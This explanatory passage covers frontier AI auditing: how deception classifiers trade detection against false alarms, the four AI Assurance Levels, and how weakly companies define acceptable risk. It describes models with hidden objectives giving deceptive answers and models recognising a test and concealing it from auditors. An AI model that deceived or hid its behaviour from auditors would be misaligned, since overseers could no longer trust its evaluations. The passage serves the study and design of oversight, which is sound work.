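An independent verifier would reproduce the results in a secure computing environment, compare them with thresholds fixed beforehand, and publish the outcome whether or not it was favourable. The classifiers and smaller versions of the second experiment are considered feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full experiments on models with more than 405 billion are not yet feasible in such environments.

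Internal evidence needs statistical support of its own. Seth and Sankarapu cite classifiers that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, only about 1% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. The classifiers were also trained on deception that researchers had arranged, and a hidden objective might look different. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that internal evidence could also give false assurance, so they want several methods to agree. They would revise their position if ordinary tests routinely caught hidden-objective failures before release, or if internal evidence proved no better than those tests at distinguishing aligned models from misaligned ones.

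### How much access an audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) answers part of this criticism by defining four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. The paper recommends the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors get more non-public information, rely less on company statements and examine the whole organisation. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

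Greater access would help auditors most with the assumptions that leave records. Training files, governance documents and staff interviews could show whether a developer reused test data or changed a system after the test. But many developers have yet to define how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and all 12 scored below 25% for defining the risk they would accept. An auditor can verify a 0.1% bound at such a company but still not know whether 0.1% is low enough.

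Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to list their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. If the chatbot's system prompt changed, the 0.1% limit would lapse until the auditor repeated the test or showed that the change didn't matter.

Their highest level would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but not concealment by the model. An honest developer could provide every file and still not know that its model had recognised the test.
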